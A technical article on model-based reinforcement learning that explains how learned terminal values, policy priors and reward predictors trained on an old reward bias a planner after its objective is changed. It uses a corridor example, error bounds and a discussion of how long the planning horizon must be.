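# Stale Learned Value Functions When a Planner's Objective Is Changed

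## Which parts of a planner still encode the old objective?

In model-based reinforcement learning, a machine learns to predict the results of its actions, then chooses actions by searching through those predictions, which is called planning. The search serves an objective, which a programmer writes as a reward to maximise (or as a cost, the negative of a reward, to minimise). The predictions describe the world, not the objective, so the planner should be able to reuse them when the reward changes. But many planners also contain parts learned from the old reward, and if those stay in place after the change, they keep biasing the search toward the old goal.

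### The basic terms

A four-legged robot might learn to walk forward before its owner decides that it should walk sideways instead. The robot's *state* is everything about it that affects what happens next, such as its joint angles and the speed and tilt of its body. An *action* is one set of commands to the motors, and the controller issues a new one many times a second. After each step, the *reward* function r gives a number, which for walking forward is the distance the robot has just moved forward. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. If the robot received a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ were 0.99, its return would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

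A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. A *value function*, V, estimates the return that a policy will collect from a given state onward, and a *critic*, Q, estimates it for a given state and first action. Both are usually neural networks. For the walking robot, V is high when the body is upright and already moving forward, and low when the robot lies on its back. Sidestepping quickly adds nothing to V because sidesteps earned no reward in training. A *world model* learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.

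The world model describes the robot's body and the floor, which stay the same whichever way the robot should walk. V, Q and the policy also depend on one particular reward. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) points out that in robotics generally, the physics stays constant while the targets vary, yet developers usually train a value function for one fixed reward and can do little with it on a new task.

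### How a planner scores a sequence of actions

A planner simulates a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Starting from the present state s₀, it feeds a candidate sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on through the world model, which returns the states s₁, s₂ and onward to s_H. The sequence then gets a score:

```
score = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_H−1, a_H−1)  +  γ^H V(s_H)
```

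The terms in r are the running rewards, which the planner adds up step by step. The last term is the terminal value, a single learned estimate of the total reward beyond the horizon. Some planners use Q instead of V for this term. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula in control engineering terms, with costs in place of rewards, and *VIP-Loco* (2026) applies it to legged robots.

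After finding a good sequence of actions, the planner carries out only the first one, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. This is called model predictive control. Replanning corrects many errors in the later part of a plan, but it doesn't correct errors in V, because each new plan's score includes the terminal value from V.

A sampling planner generates many candidate sequences, partly at random, and scores each one. It then generates a new batch closer to the high scorers, and after a few rounds it settles on a plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) does this by averaging the sequences with weights that grow exponentially with the score. A point of score counts the same in this average whether it comes from the running rewards or the terminal value. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC,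 a planner built on this method that learns its world model, critic and policy together and looks only five steps ahead.

Tree search suits problems with a limited set of actions, such as board games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which builds a tree of possible futures from the present state. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, guided by the returns found so far and by a learned policy, and adds one new node at the end, the leaf. A network supplies V for the leaf. The search then computes the score above for the path, with H equal to the leaf's depth, and includes it in a running average for each action on the path. Promising actions get more simulations, and MuZero tends to choose the action that got the most. It starts a new search at the next step.

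### Why redirection looks easy

The first part of the score does not tie the search to one reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) states the expectation that planning can reuse the same dynamics for different reward functions without adaptation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) explains that this is possible because a learned dynamics model predicts consequences independently of how anyone will later value them. Reiter and colleagues call adaptability "inherent" in model predictive control and write "needs retraining" for ordinary reinforcement learning.

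An experiment on an 11.5-ton excavator supports these claims. In *Precision at Speed*, Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the machine's dynamics in each of three separate one-hour runs. Each run had a different objective: to follow a path on a timetable, to follow it without exceeding a reference pace, or to follow it as fast as accuracy allows. Their MPPI planner plans 30 steps (1.2 seconds) ahead and has no terminal value. They then tested each of the three models under each of the three objectives. On ordinary targets, the mean path error stayed near one centimetre in all nine pairings, and accuracy depended mainly on the current objective rather than the one used in training.

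The excavator is a favourable case. All three objectives reward path-following at every step, so a 1.2-second lookahead covers nearly everything that matters. Its planner also has no learned values that could go out of date.

### Why planners carry learned values all the same

Without a terminal value, a planner does not account for anything past its horizon. Lengthening the horizon takes more computation and gives the world model's errors more steps to accumulate. A good terminal value avoids both problems. Reiter and colleagues explain that the closer it is to the true future cost, the shorter the horizon can be.

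Two experiments show how planners perform without a value function. Hansen and colleagues tested a planner with no terminal value, a ten-step horizon and a perfect simulator instead of a learned model. It did well at locomotion, where each step forward is rewarded immediately, but failed at tasks with rare rewards. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, trained world models in mazes and in the box-pushing game Sokoban, moved the goal, and ran a tree search with the new reward and no value function. With their best-informed models, the search reached the new goal in 78 to 100 percent of trials from nearby starts. From the most distant starts, it succeeded in 22 percent of trials in the larger flat maze and none in the larger three-dimensional maze.

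The learned models accounted for few of the failures. Across all tasks, the search succeeded 75.6 percent of the time with the learned models and 79.3 percent with a perfect simulator. Distant goals were too far away for an uninformed search limited to 256 tree expansions per move.

A short-horizon planner relies on V to account for the distant future, which includes much of what people would call the goal. Hansen and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid that has to run, where planning with the model can handle accurate joint movement while the long-term value estimates can guide the direction of running. For the robot that must now walk sideways, the direction is the part that has changed.

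### What the switch leaves in place

In a program, changing the objective can be as small as editing one line. The scoring routine looks roughly like this:

```
def score(state, actions):
    total = 0
    for t in range(H):
        total += gamma**t * reward(state, actions[t])   # r becomes r′
        state = world_model(state, actions[t])          # unchanged
    return total + gamma**H * V(state)                  # unchanged, trained on r
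```

A planner component is *stale* if it learned from the old reward and remains in use after the change. The clearest example is the terminal value. After the edit, the planner adds H steps of the new reward r′ to a terminal value that estimates the old return, so the sum measures neither objective. A sound score would need the value function for r′, which has not been trained at the moment of the switch. In *Residual-MPPI*, which presents a method for giving trained controllers additional tasks, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) note that the value function changes with the new reward. They give this as one reason why MuZero and the successor of TD-MPC cannot take on such tasks directly.

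The policy prior is the learned policy that proposes actions to the planner. TD-MPC adds action sequences from the policy to its random ones, and MuZero's search first tries the actions the policy rates as likely. A stale prior therefore affects which sequences the planner scores, but not the score any given sequence gets. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) measured how a policy lags in a system whose reward keeps changing during training because it is inferred from observed behaviour. At each checkpoint, the experimenters used the planner's current objective to score the policy's own plan, the planner's output and the best plan the planner had sampled. While the reward was changing, the policy's plan scored worse than the best sampled plan, and the gap was larger when the reward changed faster. The planner's output scored closer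 to the best plan. The policy was still learning and caught up once the reward had settled, which a frozen policy cannot do.

The reward function in the scoring routine may itself be a neural network. TD-MPC and MuZero both use learned reward predictors, and Tamassia and colleagues point out that such a predictor stays tied to the training objective when the task changes. Unless the programmer replaces it, the planner keeps optimizing only the old objective. Replacing it can be difficult because the model's internal state is a list of unlabelled numbers, none of them identified as, say, sideways speed. Programmers usually handle this by relabelling, which means replacing the rewards stored with old experience with those of the new objective and training a new predictor on the result. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) deliberately keeps its reward predictor frozen so that the objective stays fixed while the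 world model adapts to changed physics.

The previous plan also reflects the old objective, but to a lesser extent. TD-MPC starts each search from the plan it found one step earlier, shifted forward by one action, and at the switch that plan is to walk forward. Hansen and colleagues add wide random variation around it, and every later search uses the new reward, so its influence should fade within a few steps without any retraining.

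The world model's internal states are harder to separate from the old objective. MuZero compresses its observations into a hidden state trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so the state need not preserve any other information. TD-MPC also trains its predicted states to match its encodings of later observations, but its model still concentrates on information that helps predict reward. Tamassia and colleagues class the internal states of both planners as fully dependent on the training rewards, and those of Dreamer, a family of world models that also learn to reconstruct their observations, as partly dependent. If sideways speed never helped predict the forward reward, the internal state may lack it, and then no new reward function can recover it.

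Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC to walk with two simulated bodies and then let it learn to run. Freezing the network that encodes observations hardly slowed the learning. Freezing the dynamics network as well slowed it substantially, which suggests that the learned dynamics had absorbed something specific to walking. Walking and running are similar tasks that reward the same direction of travel, so a change of direction could well slow learning more.

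Even a world model trained without rewards partly reflects the old objective, because the old policy determined which data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues observe that such data cluster around the behaviour that was best for the old task. They add random noise to the policy's actions during collection, and in one version of their method they later update the model with data that the planner gathers under the new objective.

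### Three kinds of change

How much a stale value function misleads the planner depends on how the new objective relates to the old one. In a *full replacement*, an unrelated reward r′ replaces r, as when the robot must stop walking forward and walk sideways. V still estimates return under r, so it remains high for states of fast forward motion, which now earn nothing.

An *add-on reward* adds a term to the old objective. Wang and colleagues define the new objective as ωr + r_R, where r is the old reward, ω is its weight, and r_R is the added reward. In one of their test cases, which is close to the running example, a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant has learned to move along one axis and now also earns reward for moving along the perpendicular axis. Here V is more incomplete than wrong. It leaves out all future r_R, and its estimate of future r assumes that the robot will behave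 as before beyond the horizon.

A *new constraint* leaves the reward unchanged but forbids some states or actions, so the planner maximises the same score over only the sequences that stay within the limits. *VIP-Loco* constrains joint positions and body speeds, and *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) adds safety constraints at deployment to a planner with a learned terminal value. V still measures the right reward, but it may include reward from routes that the constraint has closed, which makes it too high for the states that lead to them.

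The boundary between the last two kinds depends on the implementation. A strict constraint can leave the planner with no permissible plan, so engineers often subtract a penalty for each violation instead, as Reiter and colleagues describe. The penalty is a negative add-on reward, so the planner can choose a plan that violates the constraint if that plan gains enough reward elsewhere, including reward that only the stale V predicts.

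## When does an old terminal value change the planner's choice?

A stale terminal value makes every plan's score wrong, but the planner only compares scores. If V overrates all plans by the same amount, the planner still chooses the best one. The choice changes only when the error favours a worse plan over a better one by more than the difference between their true scores.

### The error in a plan's score

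Let V_old be the value function for the old reward and V_new the one for the new reward, each assuming the best possible behaviour under its own reward. Their difference at a state s is

```
D(s) = V_old(s) − V_new(s)
```

D is positive where the old value function overrates a state and negative where it underrates one. Since V_old equals V_new + D, the planner's score after the switch splits into two parts:

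```
stale score = running rewards + γ^H V_new(s_H)  +  γ^H D(s_H)
            =           correct score           +  γ^H D(s_H)
```

If the world model is accurate, the correct score for a plan is the return from carrying it out and then acting optimally from then on. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains that a short-horizon planner solves the long-horizon problem exactly if its terminal cost is the optimal value function and the same discount factor applies throughout.

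Suppose that plan A is better than plan B, and that their correct scores differ by a gap G. The planner picks B anyway when

```
γ^H × [ D(end of B) − D(end of A) ]  >  G
```

A constant D therefore does not change the planner's choice, however large it is. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) includes a proof that uses the fact that adding a constant to the terminal cost leaves the control problem unchanged.

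Even a constant terminal value can change the planner's choice when some plans end the episode before the horizon. Those plans never receive the terminal value, so the constant raises only the scores of the other plans, and the agent may put off finishing. In tree search, the leaves lie at different depths, so a constant adds more to the score at a shallow leaf than at a deep one.

MPPI averages over many sequences, so it does not switch sharply from A to B. The stale term multiplies the weight of B relative to A by exp(γ^H × [D(end of B) − D(end of A)] / temperature). A difference too small to reverse the ranking still shifts the average toward B.

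In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a small enough error in the terminal value has no effect on a planner that picks the single best plan. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) restates a theorem that, for such problems, a planner that looks one step ahead still behaves optimally if its value function is within some threshold of the optimal one in every state.

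### A corridor with the reward moved to the other end

A corridor has eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10. At each step the agent moves left, stays or moves right, and the episode ends when it enters square 0 or square 10. The old reward was 1 for entering square 10 and nothing otherwise. The new reward is 1 for entering square 0 and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, the horizon is 3, the world model is perfect, and the agent starts on square 6.

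Under the old reward, an agent on square 9 was one step from the reward, so V_old(9) = 1. Each square further away multiplies the value by 0.9, so V_old(8) = 0.9 and V_old(7) = 0.81. V_new is the mirror image, with V_new(1) = 1 and V_new(2) = 0.9. A three-step plan from square 6 can take the agent anywhere from square 3 to square 9. No such plan reaches either end of the corridor, so the running rewards are all zero and the planner's choice depends only on the terminal value.

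| Plan ends on square | V_old | V_new | D | Stale score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.810 | −0.279 | 0.387 | 0.590 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 | 0.531 | 0.430 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.729 | 0.314 |

The plan that ends on 3 is really better than the plan that ends on 9, by 0.277. But D is 0.848 higher at 9 than at 3, which is 0.618 after multiplying by γ³ = 0.729. This exceeds 0.277, so the planner chooses the wrong plan and the agent moves right to square 7.

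From square 7, the agent could enter square 10 within three steps. But the planner uses the new reward inside its horizon, and that reward is zero for entering 10. Entering 10 also ends the episode, so the planner adds no terminal value and the plan scores 0. Any plan that ends on 9 still scores 0.729. Such plans can start with a step right or a pause from square 7, any action from square 8, and a pause or a step left from square 9. The agent therefore stays on squares 7 to 9 and never collects the old or new reward. Its exact position depends on how the planner breaks ties.

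Replanning does not correct this. If the planner breaks ties in favour of pausing, the agent stops on square 7 and, at every step, plans to be on square 9 three steps later. Reiter and colleagues note that the best policy for a finite horizon generally depends on how much time is left, unless the terminal cost is the optimal value. The corridor agent always has three steps left, so it can put off moving right forever.

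Errors in a value function can also add up over successive decisions. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) considers a planner that looks one step ahead and uses a learned value function whose error is at most ε. Each decision can lose up to 2ε, so the total loss after N steps is at most 2Nε. This is a worst-case bound for any value error, whether or not it comes from staleness. In the corridor example, the agent can keep losing because the same error recurs at every step.

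Setting the terminal value to zero makes every plan from square 6 score 0, so the planner no longer favors moving right, but it does not favor moving left either. If it breaks ties at random, the agent wanders until it either enters square 10 or reaches square 3, where a three-step plan can collect the new reward. It reaches square 3 first with probability 4/7, about 57 percent. With V_old it never reaches square 3, so in this corridor the old value function is worse than a terminal value of zero.

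The agent's choice also depends on its starting square. An agent that starts on square 3 goes left even with V_old, because three steps left earn 0.9² = 0.81 in running reward, while the best alternative, ending on square 6, scores 0.531. An agent that starts on square 4 is one step too far away and goes right. With a longer horizon, the agent would succeed from more starting squares.

### When the old value helps and when it misleads

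Dropping the terminal value also introduces an error, equivalent to D = −V_new. *TACTIC* (2026) uses MPPI to control a robot arm that touches its surroundings along its whole length. It reports 6 successes in 10 trials in a maze with a learned terminal value and 2 in 10 without it. Ten trials is a small sample, but the lower success rate fits what Hansen and colleagues found with rare rewards. An old value function is worth keeping if its ranking of the end states is closer to V_new's than treating them all as zero would be.

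An old terminal value is likely to change the planner's choice when the old and new goals have requirements in common. In *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control*, Morita, Yamamori and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that balances on two wheeled legs while following a target speed and turning rate. On flat ground, using MPPI without a terminal value, the robot fell early when planning 40 or 50 steps ahead but stayed upright at 60 or 70. With a learned terminal value, planning 40 steps ahead worked about as well as planning 70 without one.

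Their value function takes the target as an input, so it was not stale. But the falls show that the planner could not judge balance from its short horizon alone, and the robot needs balance at every speed. A state from which the robot will topple has low value under both V_old and V_new, and the part they share cancels in D. A value function trained for one speed should therefore still help prevent falls at another, though it would also favour plans that end at the old speed.

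A problem from control theory puts numbers on a mild change. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a system whose state is a single number x, which the controller should bring to zero. Each action u moves x by 2u and costs x² + ru², where r is the price of effort. The optimal value function is always a multiple of x², and a change in r alters only the multiple. If r rises from 0.5 to 5, his formulas give these results:

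| Controller after the change | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Old policy, unchanged | 18% |
| One-step planner with the old terminal value | 2.8% |
| One-step planner with the old policy's cost, recalculated under the new r | 0.3% |

Even one step of planning with the new cost removes most of the loss here, because the old value function still has the right shape. Bertsekas explains this by showing that planning amounts to a step of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by successive approximation. The remaining loss shrinks faster than the error in the terminal cost when that cost is close to the optimal one. A terminal cost that is too far off can make the planner perform badly, and Bertsekas names this as the typical reason for failure.

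*Opposed goals* cause large terminal-value errors of the most damaging kind. In the corridor, V_old rises toward square 10 while V_new falls, so D rises more steeply than V_old does. Unrelated goals are less harmful on average because the old value function favors moves toward the new goal in some places and away from it in others.

A new reward that is small relative to the old one can lose to the old terminal value even when it lies within the horizon. Suppose that entering square 0 gives a reward of only 0.4. An agent on square 1 could collect it in one step, but walking three steps right to square 4 scores 0.729 × 0.590 = 0.430 under the old terminal value, so the planner goes right. From square 3, where the new reward is discounted by a factor of 0.81, the planner goes left only if the reward exceeds 0.656.

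A programmer can easily create this imbalance by accident, for example by writing the new reward in metres per second when the old one was in centimetres per second. The old terminal value then gets a hundred times too much weight relative to the running rewards. If the new reward is instead on a much larger scale than the old one, the terminal value hardly counts and the planner becomes short-sighted.

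Engineers often set the weight of the terminal value by hand; *TACTIC*, for example, multiplies it by 0.1. A small weight reduces the harm when running rewards already distinguish the plans, as on square 3. It would not help on square 6, where all the running rewards are zero, so the plan ending on 9 scores highest at any positive weight.

*A new constraint* removes routes without adding any, so it cannot raise the optimal value, and D is never negative. D is largest where the best route went through the forbidden region and the detour is long, which is often right at the region's edge.

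Suppose a new wall crosses the direct path to a goal. The planner excludes plans that pass through the wall, but V_old still scores squares by their distance to the goal as if the wall were absent. The agent walks up to the wall and stops, because a step sideways lowers V_old. Staying put scores higher than starting around the wall unless the planning horizon is long enough for the detour to end closer to the goal than the agent's current position.

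An experiment on an industrial robot arm comes close to this case. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) had the arm move between two targets with a thin rod in the way. Without a value function, the planner got stuck trying to pass under the rod. With one, it lifted the arm over the rod, even though this raised the cost at first. They had trained the value function on rods close to one orientation. When they turned the rod well beyond that range, the arm could no longer reliably find a way around, but the planner's hard constraints still prevented collisions. An outdated value function can thus make the robot fail at its task without making it unsafe, provided that the planner enforces the safety constraints.

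### How far values can move

The size of the reward change limits how wrong V_old can be. Let δ be the largest change in reward for any state and action, max|r′ − r|, and let Δ be the largest difference between V_new and V_old at any state. The optimal value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, s′:

```
V_old(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a)  + γ V_old(s′) ]
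V_new(s) = max over a of [ r′(s, a) + γ V_new(s′) ]
```

For any one action, the two brackets differ by at most δ in the reward and γΔ in the next state's value. The maximum of a set of numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any of them, so V_old(s) and V_new(s) also differ by at most δ + γΔ. This holds at every state, including the one where the difference is largest, which gives

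```
Δ ≤ δ + γΔ,   and therefore   Δ ≤ δ / (1 − γ)
```

Csáji and Monostori prove this bound for costs and show that it also holds for Q. With γ = 0.99, changing the reward by 0.01 can change a value by as much as 1, because the difference may add up over every step.

The bound also limits the stale term, because D can differ between two end states by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The planner therefore still chooses the better plan whenever the gap G exceeds γ^H × 2δ/(1 − γ). This guarantee is often too weak to use in practice. In the corridor, δ is 1 and the bound on Δ is 10, but the largest actual difference is 0.57 because an episode gives a reward only once.

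The bound is exact when the reward rises by the same amount everywhere and episodes never end. Every value then rises by δ/(1 − γ), so D is constant and the planner's choices stay the same, even though the error in V is as large as it can be. The bound is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a separate bound for each pair of states instead of one calculated from a single maximum, which can be tighter where the reward change matters little.

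A reward change in one place can alter values everywhere because a value counts all future rewards. For a fixed policy and unchanged dynamics, a derivation in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) reduces to

```
v₁ − v₂ = (I − γP)⁻¹ (r₁ − r₂)
```

Here v₁ and v₂ list the policy's values in every state under the rewards r₁ and r₂, I is the identity matrix, and P contains the policy's transition probabilities between states. The inverse matrix equals I + γP + γ²P² + ..., so each entry is the expected number of visits to one state from a given starting state, with later visits discounted. A local reward change therefore affects the value of every state from which the policy can reach the states whose rewards changed.

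The old policy in the corridor always walks right. Removing the reward at square 10 lowers the policy's value by 1 on square 9 and by 0.43 on square 1, at the opposite end. Adding a reward at square 0 doesn't change the policy's value, because the policy never goes there. V_new rises only once the policy changes too. An agent that only re-evaluates its old policy would learn that square 10 is worthless, but not that square 0 is worth visiting.

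Easily reversed moves limit how much D can vary between end states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if two states can each reach the other with certainty within k steps, their optimal values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and k = 6, this limit is about 5.9, while values can range up to 100. D can differ between the two states by at most twice the limit. But reversible moves also shrink the gap G between good and bad plans, so the planner can still choose wrongly, as in the corridor example, where the agent could turn around at any time but never does.

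Similarity between the old and new rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by keeping its old policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds this loss for an agent that follows the best policy for the old reward and does no planning under the new one. The bound grows with a measure of distance between the two rewards and with how far their best policies stray from the situations used to measure that distance.

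All these bounds describe worst cases, and Csáji and Monostori found typical changes to be much milder. They trained a scheduler to assign tasks to 20 resources, such as machines, and then disrupted it with an unexpected event. Continuing to learn from the obsolete value function was much more efficient than starting from scratch. But their scheduler kept correcting its values after the event, whereas a planner with a frozen terminal value repeats the same error at every step.

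## Does a longer planning horizon fix the problem?

Lengthening the horizon H reduces the effect of a stale terminal value on a plan's score, because the discount γ^H on that value shrinks and the planner adds up more steps of the new reward before using it. With an infinite horizon, the stale value would have no effect on the score. How long a finite horizon must be to fix the problem depends mostly on the discount factor and on where the new reward lies.

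### The guarantee for H-step lookahead

Suppose the world model is perfect, the search always finds the highest-scoring plan, and the planner replans after every action. Let ε be the largest error in the terminal value at any state.

At the last simulated step, the planner computes the maximum of one reward plus γ times the terminal value. The reward is exact, so the result is off by at most γε. Each earlier step multiplies this bound by γ again. After H − 1 steps in total, the planner has an estimate U for every state it could move to next, with an error of at most γ^(H−1) ε.

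The planner then takes the action with the highest r′ + γU, a sum that is off by at most γ^H ε. In the worst case the sum is too high by that amount for the chosen action and too low by the same amount for the best one, so a single choice can cost up to 2γ^H ε. The loss can recur at every later step, discounted by a further γ each time, and 1 + γ + γ² + ... equals 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

```
lost return ≤ 2 γ^H ε / (1 − γ)
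```

For H = 1 this is an older result by Singh and Yee, which Sikchi and colleagues take as their point of comparison.

The guarantee is weak at commonly used discount factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, and a worst-case change of reward makes ε equal to 100. The bound is then 20,000 × 0.99^H. No agent can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative until H reaches 528. Reducing it to 1 takes a horizon of 986.

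The weight of the terminal value in the score shows why:

| Horizon H | γ^H at γ = 0.9 | γ^H at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% |

At TD-MPC's horizon of five steps and γ = 0.99, the old value function keeps 95 percent of its weight.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound comes from replanning. An agent that replans can put off the good action indefinitely, as the corridor agent does. If the agent instead carried out all H actions before planning again, it would rely on the terminal value only once every H steps, and the denominator would become 1 − γ^H. At γ = 0.99 and H = 5, that makes the bound about five times smaller. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, prove a similar result for training with approximate values, where policies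 that vary from step to step can have a guarantee better by a factor of order 1 − γ. Replanning is still worthwhile in practice because it corrects errors in the world model, which this bound assumes is exact.

### How far ahead the corridor agent must look

In the corridor, the agent on square 6 walked toward the old goal at square 10 because its three-step plans could not reach the new goal at square 0. With a horizon of H = 5, it still goes right. A plan that moves left for five steps ends on square 1 and scores 0.254, while waiting on square 9 scores 0.9⁵ = 0.590. With H = 6, a plan can enter square 0 on its sixth step, which earns 0.9⁵ = 0.590 in running reward. Waiting on square 9 now scores only 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the agent goes left.

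A horizon of nine is enough from every square in this corridor. The general bound is much looser. With ε set to the actual error of 0.57, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only at H = 24.

Now suppose the old reward was 10 instead of 1. Waiting on square 9 then scores 10 × 0.9^H, and the new goal still scores 0.590. Having the new goal within the horizon no longer suffices, and the agent keeps going right until H reaches 27. If γ is 0.99, H must reach 235. In general, for a new reward R that takes d steps to collect and a highest old value V_peak within reach, the planner needs H ≥ d and also

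```
H > (d − 1) + log(V_peak / R) / log(1/γ)
```

The required horizon grows with the distance to the new reward and with the logarithm of the ratio of old value to new reward. This logarithm is divided by log(1/γ), so the same ratio adds more steps when γ is close to 1. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds about 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99.

The old value can be much larger than the new reward even when the individual rewards are the same size. At γ = 0.99, an old reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a value of 100. If the new objective gives a single reward of 1 that is six steps away and ends the episode, the planner would need a horizon of 464 steps to prefer it.

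The corridor is a hard case partly because collecting the new reward ends the episode and forfeits the old terminal value. If entering square 0 did not end the episode, a plan could collect the reward in six steps and walk back to square 9 in nine more. It would end on the same square as the plan that waits there, so both would get the same old terminal value, and a horizon of 15 would be enough however large the old reward had been.

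The robot that should walk sideways is in this easier position. If the horizon is long enough, the robot can plan to turn, sidestep for a while and return to full forward speed by step H without losing any terminal value. Because it replans at every step, it keeps postponing the return to forward walking, which helps it meet the new objective.

The other feature is that the new reward comes all at once. Suppose instead that every step before reaching square 0 gives a reward of −1, and that square 10 no longer ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and the old reward of 10, the agent turns left at H = 16, whereas it needed H = 235 with the single reward. Each extra step of lookahead adds to the penalty the planner calculates for waiting on square 9.

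### Stability with the wrong terminal cost

Control engineers have long studied how much the terminal cost matters. They usually judge this by stability, meaning that the controlled system moves to its target and stays there, rather than by how close the return is to the best possible.

One way to get stability is to match the terminal cost to the objective. *Unconstrained receding-horizon control of nonlinear systems*, by Jadbabaie, Yu and Hauser, uses a control Lyapunov function as the terminal cost. This is a function of the state that the controller can always decrease until the system reaches the target. Roughly, it must also be an upper bound on the remaining cost. A stale value function generally doesn't qualify, because it decreases toward the old target.

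A long enough planning horizon can stabilise the system even when the terminal cost does not match the objective. Jadbabaie and Hauser (2005), in *On the stability of receding horizon control with a general terminal cost*, prove that some finite horizon always stabilises the system without a terminal cost or terminal constraint, and they extend the result to general non-negative terminal costs. *Estimation of CD4+ T Cell Count Parameters in HIV/AIDS Patients* (2016) applies the theorem and states its conditions. If the cost has quadratic bounds and the system starts in a region where the total future cost is limited, every horizon above some threshold T* stabilises the system. The theorem does not give a value for T*.

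This argument does not depend on discounting. Every step away from the target is penalized, so the penalties for a long enough stay elsewhere add up to more than a limited terminal bonus. The original corridor does not meet that condition because the agent can wait on square 9 without penalty.

*Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2024) covers a wider class of objectives, including some where even the best resting point has a cost. It describes the system with a storage function, which tracks cost that can be deferred from one moment to another. If the terminal cost is larger than the negative of this function, the system settles near the best resting point. For the system to settle exactly there, the sum of the terminal cost and the storage function must also be positive semidefinite at that point, which in effect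 means the sum has a minimum there. A terminal cost that slopes toward an old target will usually violate this second condition.

The one-number system that Bertsekas analyses makes the difference concrete. Let the price of effort be 5, the old target x = 1 and the new one x = 0, and let the planner keep the exact old cost-to-go as its terminal cost. Working out where the system comes to rest gives:

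| Horizon H | Resting point (new target 0, old target 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.03 |

The one-step planner goes all the way to the old target because it counts running cost only for the present state, which it can no longer change. Each further step of lookahead multiplies the remaining offset from the new target by 0.42. The system never settles exactly on the new target, but with five steps it comes close. But a five-step horizon has almost no effect in the corridor with a large old reward.

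### What a longer horizon costs

The world model's errors build up over the simulated steps, and a lemma in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds their effect. If the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_P in total, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of an H-step problem shifts by at most H(H − 1)/2 × ε_P. The multiplier on ε_P is 10 at H = 5, 435 at H = 30 and 27,495 at H = 235.

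Sikchi and colleagues combine model error and value error in one bound for their planner, LOOP:

```
lost return ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v ]

C = ε_m × [ R_max (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1) γ^(H−1)) + H γ^H V_max ]
```

Here ε_v is the largest error in the terminal value, ε_m is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, and ε_p is the planner's loss from imperfect search. R_max and V_max are the highest reward and the highest terminal value. As H grows, the last term in the first line shrinks and C increases.

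The denominator 1 − γ^H appears because the proof assumes that the agent carries out each plan to the end. For a planner that replans after every action, the same reasoning as before gives 1 − γ. If V_max also takes its highest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ), and the search is perfect, the bound simplifies to

```
lost return ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ (1 − γ^H) E + γ^H ε_v ],   where E = γ ε_m R_max / (1 − γ)²
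```

E bounds the value error from planning forever in the learned model. The bracket is a weighted average of E and the terminal-value error ε_v, and a longer horizon puts more weight on E. By this measure, lengthening the horizon helps when ε_v exceeds E and hurts when ε_v is smaller. Sikchi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms, finding that lookahead helps when the value function is worse than the model.

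After a change of objective, the value function is often worse. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, E is 9,900 times ε_m. If the stale value function has the maximum error of 100, a longer horizon is therefore justified when the model's one-step error is below about 1 percent. If the stale error is only 10, the one-step error must be below about 0.1 percent. These are worst-case figures, and a model whose errors partly cancel will do better.

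In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the LOOP bound to TD-MPC2, the successor of TD-MPC. They keep the denominator 1 − γ^H, although TD-MPC2 replans at every step. They also compare TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its learned policy obtained, without changing the objective. The estimates were too high by 15 percent for a standing one-legged hopper, 231 percent for a trotting dog and 2,159 percent for a running humanoid.

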